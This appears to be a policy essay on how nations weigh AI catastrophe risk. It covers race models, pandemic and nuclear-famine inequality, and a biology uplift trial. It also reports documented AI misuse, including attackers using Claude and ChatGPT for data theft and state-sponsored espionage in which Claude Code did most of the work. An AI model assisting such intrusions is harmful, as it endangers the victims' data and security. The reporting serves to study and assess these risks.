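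Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. His model counts only the length and quality of those people's lives. Most people also want their children and their country to outlive them, and a government that cares about its nation's survival would accept far less than a 97 per cent risk. Bostrom acknowledges the restriction to existing people and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. His cutoffs are best read as the upper end of what a selfish government might accept. They show that such a government could take the gamble even if its own country would suffer the full loss along with everyone else.

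### What leaders want

Leaders make governments' decisions, and their interests may differ from the public's. The old leader in the table would accept twice as much risk as the average citizen because he has fewer years to lose. Leaders may also care more about winning than about survival.

Suppose a cautious policy gives a country a 30 per cent chance of beating its rival, a 70 per cent chance of defeat and no chance of extinction, while a reckless one gives a 40 per cent chance of victory, a 20 per cent chance of defeat and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. A citizen might value victory at 1, defeat at 0.8 and extinction at 0. The cautious policy is then worth 0.86 to the citizen and the reckless policy 0.56. A leader who thinks defeat is as bad as death values defeat and extinction at 0. To that leader, the cautious policy is worth 0.3 and the reckless policy 0.4, so the leader chooses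 the reckless one.

Leaders must also believe in a danger before they will weigh it against the benefits. One who dismisses warnings of extinction, as Trump did at the UN, will not consider that risk, however much he cares about his own people. The record on asteroids suggests that governments can neglect a shared danger even when scientists agree on the odds. This premise therefore seems weaker than the other two. A developer nation's people would share almost fully in the loss from extinction, but their government might not act on the risk.

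### Racing when both sides would die

Equal loss is also not enough when countries compete, because some of the benefit of going faster comes at the rival's expense.

Suppose that speeding up AI development adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction and gives the United States an advantage over China worth $5 trillion. At $10 million per life, the added risk costs Americans $3.4 trillion, so a government that counts only American interests would speed up. A global planner would not, because the American gain and the Chinese loss cancel out, while the added risk costs the world $82 trillion.

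*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this problem among competing AI companies. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all of them, but each counts only its own loss. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that sets a single pace to maximise their joint profits, they take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and 4.1 per cent under the common rule.

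On average, competition for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of that difference, and the companies' neglect of each other's losses accounts for the rest. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead, competition accounts for 44 per cent of it. The split is illustrative, because Gan sets the strength of the competition so that the model reproduces the speed he assumes. He also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six American companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

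In Gan's model each racer still gives some weight to the danger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference at all. Two nations compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do all the mental work that people do. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the AI is safe, D the loss to each nation if it is not, and I the leader's cost of deployment. The nation that follows receives a share S of the prize. The payoffs are:

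leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D is the expected loss from catastrophe, and it is the same in both lines because an unsafe AI ruins both nations whichever one deployed it. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it:

advantage of leading = (1 − 2S)πV − I

D has dropped out. Suppose the prize is worth 10, deployment costs 1, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing.

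| Loss to each nation if the AI is unsafe | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Advantage of leading | Payoff if nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −13 | −20 | 7 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −193 | −200 | 7 | 0 |

Leading is better by 7 in both rows, even though both nations would be much better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range in which nations deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It widens as D rises, because a larger loss increases the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile but leaves the motive to beat the rival unchanged. (The probability of catastrophe does not cancel completely. If the chance of safety fell to 10 per cent, the prize would be so unlikely that the advantage of leading would disappear.)

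The last column of the table is not part of Tan's comparison. A nation in the model chooses between leading and following, so someone always deploys. To see how much depends on this, let q be the chance that the rival deploys if our nation holds back. If the follower gets none of the prize, the advantage of deploying over holding back is:

πV − I − (1 − q)(1 − π)D

D cancels only if q is 1. With the numbers above, a nation that would lose 100 should deploy only if it is more than 65 per cent sure that its rival will. If it would lose 1,000, it needs to be more than 96.5 per cent sure. A larger shared loss therefore discourages deployment, unless the nation is certain that its rival will deploy.

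Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons involves the same assumption. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so q is 0 and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan argues that AGI is different because waiting protects nobody once a race has begun and the rival will accelerate by default. He accepts that a large enough danger can sustain cooperation before a race begins, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found in another model.

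Tan's result therefore describes the last days of a race, when a government is sure that its rival is about to deploy, and is less convincing for earlier stages. He lets safety improve with time, but both payoffs use the level of safety at the moment of deployment, so a nation cannot gain by delaying the launch.

His model also shows how fear of extinction can speed up a race. Suppose a nation thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. The advantage of leading then rises by D times the difference between these probabilities (0.1), from 7 to 17 if D is 100 and from 7 to 107 if D is 1,000. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium". If both nations believe their own AI is safer, each has a reason to go first, and that reason gets stronger the worse they think a catastrophe would be. A nation that trusted its rival's engineers more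 than its own would have a reason to let the rival go first.

Either making the deployer liable for the harm or sharing the prize would close the suicide region in Tan's model. Sharing works because, if S is one-half, the first term in the formula for the advantage of leading is zero, so the leader gains nothing over the follower while bearing the whole cost of deployment. Tan's planner counts a loss of D for each player, or 2D in total. If the players are the United States and China, this total still leaves out the losses of almost four-fifths of humanity.

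### When a high risk leads to restraint

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a choice that Tan leaves out, in which each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it as safe as possible. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale. Unlike in some earlier models, C can be greater than 1, so catastrophe can be worse than losing to the rival.

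A simplified version of the model shows how the size of C can change a state's decision. Suppose the two states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has half a chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause and is then sure to arrive first, it gets 0.85 − 0.15C. A state therefore gains by breaking the pause only if C is below about 2.3. If the loser keeps benefits worth 0.3, the pause is worth 0.65 to each state and the cutoff for C falls to about 1.3. States have less reason to break the pause when the winner's advantage is smaller, as Roussel and colleagues also find in the full model.

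This version leaves out differences in capability and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. When Roussel and colleagues include them, four situations are possible. If losing control would do very great harm, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the harm would be somewhat smaller, each prefers a joint pause but will race if it expects the other to. In the third situation, the state in front pauses while the one behind races to overtake it. If the harm would be small, and especially if the states are nearly level, both race. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive, because neither state can count on winning.

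States act on the harm they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is rising. They cite expert statements and polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is better evidence about voters than about the people who would order a pause. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors also hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Still, the paper's result that a pause can be in a state's own interest if the harm is great enough does not depend on the polls, because it follows from the structure of the game.

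*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that build up their capabilities while a safety threshold rises at its own steady rate. If the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as that firm moves further above it. At any moment, the firms can switch between racing at full speed, pausing, and "pacing", which means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

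Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress, with full-speed racing set at 1. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time. The outcome depends on two cutoffs:

| Hazard of racing | Example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Result |
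|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Firms race, and permanent joint pacing cannot last |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing can be stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing can be stable, but a policy of always racing cannot |

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is smaller than that, both prefer to race. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress continues. Once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never stops.

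In this model, the leader may race even when the risk is high. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader loses too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it races permanently. Secrecy also makes cooperation harder. When firms see each other's progress only after a delay, racing remains a possible outcome at every level of danger, and at intermediate levels they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short. Faster safety progress and greater patience both favour pacing.

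Fudenberg and Koh's model is about firms, though they think its results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the players also counted losses to society, as a government that cared about its people's lives would.

The models disagree about the effect of danger mainly because they make different assumptions about what one player's restraint can achieve:

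| Model | Choice | Can restraint by one player reduce the danger? | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Lead or follow | No, the rival deploys anyway | A larger loss does not deter deployment |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | Yes, especially if the rival also pauses | A high enough cost makes a pause self-interested |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Any speed, at any time | Yes, if the player is in the lead | High risk makes constant racing unstable |

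In the simplified game for Roussel and colleagues, C appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels if the rival is racing and a pause at home would not reduce the danger, just as D cancels for Tan. A shared loss can therefore restrain governments that can see what their rivals are doing and expect restraint in return, but it does little to restrain a government that thinks its rival will deploy next month regardless.

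### Safer at home and more dangerous worldwide

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) finds that a developer nation that regulates its own companies to protect its people can raise the risk for everyone, including them. In the model, one country leads and another follows six months behind. The follower does some of its own research but makes about 81 per cent of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Gan assumes that the follower learns how to make AI safe half as fast as the leader.

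Gan assumes that, at full speed, the leader's own AI has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over 18 months. He takes this figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate. He then tests several rules the leader could impose on itself. One caps the monthly risk, so its developers slow down just enough to stay under the cap and move the computing power they save into safety research. Another requires researchers to use AI models that are some months old. If we ignore the follower, the cap lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 per cent, and the older models lower it to 68 per cent. The table shows what happens when the follower keeps racing.

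| Leader's policy | Global chance of catastrophe | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | Global chance if both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |

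(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.) Both harmful rules slow the leader late in development, when its AI is already very capable and each extra month is dangerous. The follower then catches up, with equally powerful AI but much less knowledge of how to control it. Under the ceiling, the risk from the leading country's own laboratories falls by 10 points, but the total risk to its citizens rises by 17 points. Regulators who looked only at their own laboratories would miss that increase. A government that cares only about its own people should reject such a rule, provided it measures the global risk.

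Restraint that begins early works much better. In the last row of the table, the leader spreads the delay over the whole period and gives a quarter of its computing power to safety, which halves the global risk.

However, the increase in global risk depends on Gan's assumption, in the main results, that the danger from both countries ends when either finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the other programme. If both continue to the end, as in the last column, the ceiling leaves the global risk at 99 per cent and the use of older models lowers it to 97. The two rules then do no harm, but a pause by the leader alone loses most of its benefit.

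If both countries pause together for 24 months and continue their safety research, the global risk falls to 7 per cent under the main assumption, but only to 79 per cent if both must finish. The leader could not pause for that long alone without letting the follower overtake it.

Each country would still be tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from a successful secret advance, and 1 if an inspector discovers the cheating and racing resumes. A 32 per cent chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time a secret programme would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring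 extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the dates.

A very high shared risk can also make an agreement harder to enforce. The example assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. With the scenario's figure of 80 per cent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Gan calculates that the threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, when racing has become less deadly. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement could then hold until a little after month 10, by Gan's calculation.

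## Catastrophes that strike some regions harder than others

A catastrophe can harm some countries more than others in two ways. Some events, such as an asteroid strike that destroys a city, happen in one place. Others, such as a new virus, can reach every country but kill more people where health care, food stocks or infrastructure are weak. A nuclear war would cause harm in both ways, because the blasts would kill people in the warring countries and the smoke would ruin harvests on other continents.

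A catastrophe that strikes only one place can still put everyone at equal risk beforehand. If an accident would kill a million people in one place, and everyone in the world is equally likely to be among them, the outcome would be very unequal. But until it happened, an American and a Bangladeshi would be in the same danger, so excess foreign risk would be zero. The excess is positive only if the accident is more likely, per person, to strike abroad than in the developer nation. When a danger reaches everyone, the inequality is easier to predict, because we already know which countries are short of hospital beds. Past pandemics give some idea of how large that inequality can be.

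### A repeat of the 1918 influenza

Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, estimated how many people a pandemic like that of 1918 to 1920 would have killed in 2004. They used the best surviving death registers from the earlier pandemic to count deaths above the normal number. The registers covered 27 countries, 24 American states and 9 Indian provinces, according to *Study* (2006), a news report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. In the 1918 to 1920 pandemic, Wisconsin lost 0.25 per cent of its people, while India's Central Provinces and Berar lost 7.8 per cent, a rate 31 times as high.

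Income explained about half of this variation. A 10 per cent higher income was associated with a 9 to 10 per cent lower death rate, so a country twice as rich would have roughly half the death rate. Murray and colleagues applied this relationship to 2004 incomes and estimated 62 million deaths, with a range of 51 million to 81 million. About 96 per cent of the deaths would have been in developing countries, and only 297,000 in the United States. That is 0.1 per cent of Americans and about 1 per cent of everyone else, so the excess, which is the difference between these two rates, is 90 per cent of the rate abroad.

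China would have done much worse than the United States. East Asia, where most people are Chinese, had 19 per cent of the projected deaths, or nearly 12 million, and its death rate was close to the world average. Chinese incomes have risen several times over since 2004, so the same method would give a much lower figure today.

The American figure is the most doubtful part of the projection. The US health department estimated that a pandemic like the one in 1918 would kill 1.9 million Americans. If that is right and the foreign toll stays the same, the excess falls from 90 to 36 per cent. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson noted that the assumed effect of income implies a death rate in rich countries only a third as high as in 1918, which he called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion".

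Michael Osterholm, who directs the Minnesota centre, saw no reason to expect rich countries to do better. He told CIDRAP that they rely on just-in-time supply chains, their hospitals have almost no spare capacity, and about 80 per cent of pharmaceutical products come from abroad. People in poorer countries who know how to grow their own food might even cope better with shortages.

Errors in the old registers could also have made the gap between rich and poor countries look smaller than it was. Japan's records suggest that the 1918 influenza killed between 0.47 and 0.88 per cent of the population. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts instead and found a loss of about 3.7 per cent. If registers in other poor countries also missed most of the deaths, the gap in 1918 was wider than Murray and colleagues estimated.

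Even in this unequal projection, a safeguard that removed a 1-in-1,000 chance of the pandemic would be worth $3 billion to a US government that counted only American lives and valued each at $10 million. A global planner who used the same value for every life would pay up to $620 billion.

### COVID-19

Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimate that there were 14.8 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, 2.7 times the number that countries reported to the World Health Organization (WHO). Only 100 countries had monthly national death counts for those years, including just 6 of the 47 in the WHO's Africa region. For most of the others, the researchers had to predict deaths from data such as test results, lockdown rules, temperature and rates of heart disease.

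The table breaks down a slightly earlier WHO total of 14.9 million excess deaths by the income of the country where they occurred. The shares of deaths are from *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, published by PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas, and the counts are from *COVID-19 lessons to protect populations against future pandemics*. The population shares are approximate.

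| Countries | Excess deaths | Share of deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 2.16 million | 15% | 16% |
| Upper-middle income | 4.24 million | 28% | 32% |
| Lower-middle income | 7.87 million | 53% | 43% |
| Low income | 0.64 million | 4% | 9% |

Someone in a rich country was about as likely to die in the COVID-19 pandemic as the average person in the world, probably mainly because rich countries have older populations. People aged 60 or over accounted for 82 per cent of the estimated deaths, according to *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults*. In lower-middle-income countries, the pandemic killed about 1 in 100 people of that age each year, compared with roughly 1 in 170 worldwide, but they made up a smaller share of the population there.

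Other ways of averaging make rich countries look safer. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic* pools results for 79 countries and reports 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries, 150 in upper-middle-income countries and 133 in lower-middle-income ones. Such pooling can give a small country nearly as much weight as a large one, and many of the poorest countries have no reliable counts to include.

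The United States did badly by any of these measures. Msemburi and colleagues estimate that it had 932,000 excess deaths, the fourth-highest number in the world. That is 0.28 per cent of Americans, around 50 per cent higher than the rate of about 0.19 per cent for everyone else. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* gives a higher worldwide total of 18.2 million excess deaths and ranks several southern US states close to the worst-hit regions of the world.

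China was at the other extreme. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* gives 24 excess deaths per 100,000 for the region that includes east Asia and 90 for high-income countries. These figures end in December 2021, a year before China lifted its strictest controls, so they exclude the wave that followed. Still, the order of the two developer nations was the reverse of that in the influenza projection. Wealth helps a country protect its people, but the death rate also depends on how well the government uses that wealth and how old the population is.

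### What an engineered pathogen might change

Neither pandemic is a close guide to one that someone causes deliberately with the help of AI. The 1918 influenza mostly killed young adults, while COVID-19 mostly killed the old. If an engineered pathogen killed people of all ages, having younger populations would no longer protect poor countries, and the death toll might depend on income as strongly as Murray and colleagues projected.

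Rich countries tend to get new vaccines first, but this helps them only if a vaccine arrives before most people are infected. In a faster epidemic than that, they would have to rely on masks, isolation and whatever protective equipment they had already stockpiled.

A very lethal pathogen also leaves less room for inequality, because a country cannot lose more than all of its people. Murray and colleagues thought that poor countries would bear most of the burden of an influenza pandemic however lethal the virus was, but that can't hold at every level of lethality. If one-tenth of the developer nation died, the excess loss abroad could be at most 90 per cent of the total loss there, and if half died, at most 50 per cent, even if nobody survived elsewhere. The worst pandemics would therefore harm countries more equally, and the most unequal would be those that a rich country could largely keep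 out or treat.

### How much AI adds to the biological risk

The best public test of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned them to use either only the internet or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the laboratory work of producing a virus.

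Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, though chance could explain that difference. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.6. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

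The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A real attempt would be harder, since participants had a ready-made laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into a complete project. But companies have released several generations of stronger models since then, and more practised users might get more out of them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

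Tests of knowledge look more alarming. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. They also cite a developer's study in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, although earlier studies had found little or no effect. The trial suggests that much of this knowledge did not help beginners in the laboratory. It does not estimate how much AI would help a trained biologist, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

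In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with additional protection against biological misuse. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that its model could help a novice cause severe harm and was acting as a precaution. Anthropic also could not rule out the danger. The companies took the risk seriously enough to accept some drawbacks, but their decisions are weak evidence of how large it is.

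A developer nation that regulated these companies would still not control every relevant system. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. In another study, 23 per cent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than 60 per cent of those were fully open source, so nobody can recall them once people around the world have copied them.

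It is reasonable to think that AI adds to the risk of an engineered pandemic and that the added risk is growing. But no published evidence supports a particular figure for the increase, and any estimate of expected deaths abroad has to reflect that uncertainty.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear war is the clearest case in which the size of a disaster changes who suffers most. Bombs dropped on cities start huge fires, and the soot can rise into the upper atmosphere, spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Researchers have combined models of weather, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food would remain. The table shows the change in each country's food supply in the second year under four of their scenarios.

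| War | Killed directly | Without food after two years | United States | China | India | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 27 million | 255 million | +71% | −2% | −1% | +14% |
| India and Pakistan, 250 small weapons | 52 million | 926 million | 0% | −41% | 0% | −6% |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | −79% | −82% | −18% | −37% |
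| United States and allies against Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | −99% | −100% | −65% | −77% |

The figures are rounded, so China would have slightly more than nothing in the last row. The calculations assume that countries stop trading food, that stores run out in the first year, and that people eat half of the grain that now goes to animals. The first row shows a gain because Americans feed so much grain to livestock that eating half of it would more than make up for the lost part of the harvest. The world would also have more food than before, yet 255 million people would starve because countries with food would keep it.

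In the second row, more than 900 million people starve while the United States has as much food as before the war. A selfish American government might regard that as almost entirely a disaster for other countries, but a Chinese government could not, because China would lose two-fifths of its food.

The larger wars reverse the pattern. Cold does the most damage to farming at middle and high northern latitudes, where the United States and China grow much of their food. After the 500-weapon war, both would lose about four-fifths of their food supply despite not having fought, while India, which did fight, would lose less than a fifth. India would also suffer bomb damage and radioactive contamination, which the food figures don't include. Australia would do better than most countries even after the largest war, because its wheat would grow nearly as well as now or better.

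Losing a given percentage of food would not necessarily kill the same percentage of people, and Americans start with more food to spare than Indians do. The models also leave out some ways of coping, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and food that grows without sunlight. The researchers ran most scenarios only once. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the explanation for the pattern, which is that northern harvests are especially vulnerable to cold.

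AI's contribution to this risk is much harder to judge than its contribution to biological risk. A government could plausibly mistake an AI-run cyberattack for the start of a war, or a commander could trust a faulty warning system, but nobody has measured how much either raises the chance of nuclear war. Bengio and colleagues' survey of AI risks has no chapter on war. But if AI added even 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of the 250-weapon war, it would add more than 90,000 expected famine deaths a year, with hardly any in the United States.

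### Failures of power, payments and hospitals

Many people could also die if electricity, payments or hospitals stopped working. AI agents make such failures more likely if they can act before anyone checks their decisions. Bengio and colleagues say reliability matters especially for agents in areas such as financial services and energy management. They also warn of correlated failures, in which many agents go wrong together because they are built on the same model. There is little evidence of such failures in working systems so far, so this part of the argument depends mostly on reasoning about how the systems might behave.

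The country that built the model might be hit first. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but adoption is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A fault that hurt people in proportion to their use of AI would do five times as much damage per person in a country with 50 per cent adoption as in one with 10 per cent. (Personal use is only a rough guide to whether a power grid depends on AI, of course.)

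Weak backups abroad could cancel out that difference. Suppose half the people in the developer nation depend on services that fail, and 1 in 1,000 of them die before engineers restore them. Abroad, only a tenth of the people depend on the services, but 1 in 200 of those die because there are fewer generators, technicians and spare hospital beds. Both places then have 1 death per 2,000 people. As poorer countries adopt AI, their dependence on it could rise faster than their ability to manage without it, and the excess would become positive.

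### When the developer nation is the target

Attackers choose where to strike, and they may be drawn to a developer nation such as the United States. It has many enemies, and an attack there would get more attention than one in a small country. But the United States also spends heavily on security and can retaliate against a hostile state, so some attackers would look for an easier target.

Even a modest preference for American targets would put Americans in more danger than foreigners. Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity, so an American is in more danger than the average foreigner if more than 4 per cent of the expected deaths from such attacks are in the United States. If attackers who would kill a million people chose the United States one time in ten, each American would face about two and a half times the risk of a foreigner. If they chose it half the time, each American would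 face 23 times the risk. The threshold for China is 17 per cent because it has more people.

A government that expects to be the target of an attack has good reason to act, but it can do so by making AI safer or by protecting its own territory. Safer models would protect everyone, while guarding power stations and stockpiling medicine at home would mainly protect its own people. Tighter security may even lead an attacker to strike another country instead.

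A government that protects its own people from a catastrophe also has less reason to pay for making AI safer. Suppose a pathogen has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million Americans and 60 million foreigners. At $10 million per life, removing the danger is worth $10 billion a year to Americans, so their government would pay $2 billion a year for a safeguard on AI models that removed it. If the government first buys enough protective equipment to prevent nine-tenths of the American deaths, the safeguard is worth only $1 billion a year to Americans. The government would then refuse to pay for it, even though the expected loss abroad is still 60,000 deaths a year.

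## Misuse and accidents in other countries

An engineered epidemic or a nuclear war could kill millions of people abroad. The documented harm from developer nations' AI in other countries is much smaller, and none of it has been a catastrophe. Such harm can happen in four ways. A criminal abroad can use the AI against people in their own country. A government can use AI it did not build against other countries. The developer nation's own government can use the AI abroad, for example to choose targets in a war. An AI agent can also do something abroad that nobody authorised. The recorded cases differ most in who was able to stop the harm or punish those responsible.

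### Crime against compatriots

In January 2025, a hacker took about 7.25 million membership records from Kaikatsu Club, a Japanese chain of internet cafes. Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old student from Osaka in December. According to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), investigators believe he used a program he created with ChatGPT. In July 2026, police also arrested an 18-year-old from Tokyo, who denied parts of the allegations (*18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*).

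Investigators had not confirmed any misuse of the data at the time of the first arrest. The attack also stopped some functions of the chain's app, according to Particle.news' *Tokyo Police Arrest 17-Year-Old in Kaikatsu Club App Breach*. The company and its customers therefore bore the loss. Japanese police could act because the suspects were in Japan too. Only the harm that ChatGPT added counts as harm from AI, and it isn't clear how much that was, since the student might have managed without it.

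A bigger theft in Mexico may belong in the same class. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and an OpenAI model to break into nine Mexican government agencies, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026). Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that they took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. That is more than Mexico's population, so the total probably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died. Both reports rely on research by Gambit Security, an Israeli startup. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, according to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* (2026). The prompts were in Spanish, but the attackers are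 unidentified and may not be Mexican.

### Espionage by a third state

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, although it sometimes mislabelled public information as secret.

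The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It could do little more to the attackers, since a state that sponsors hackers is unlikely to prosecute them.

Anthropic did not name the victims' countries. Some of the targets may have been American, so it is unknown how much of the harm fell outside the United States, where Claude was developed. The attackers came from China, which builds capable AI of its own, and they might have used a Chinese model if Claude had refused to help.

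Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the victims of a group it links to Russian espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole emails and software from drone manufacturers. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The citizens there had no part in building the AI and are far from the war in Ukraine.

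Some groups fit more than one class. Anthropic also describes operators, probably in Changsha, China, who used Claude to examine government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia but concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims in China. For the United States, harm to those victims is external, even though China is also a developer nation.

### Military use by the developer nation

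On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify targets and help choose weapons. Maven had included Claude since late 2024, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

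People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Minab school strike. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a separate system, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation also blamed rushed planning, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

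Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, Klare notes. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). AI was part of the targeting process, but the public evidence does not show that the victims would have lived without it.

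A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the White House replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Palantir has since added tools that check intelligence about a target for inconsistencies. But the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the families in Minab depend largely on the American government to investigate itself.

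AI can also increase civilian deaths without making any single decision worse. Maven helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. If 1 strike in 1,000 hits the wrong building, a campaign against 1,300 targets produces about one such error and a campaign against 13,000 produces about 13. The White House said American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. (A faster campaign might also end a war sooner, so more strikes need not mean more deaths overall.)

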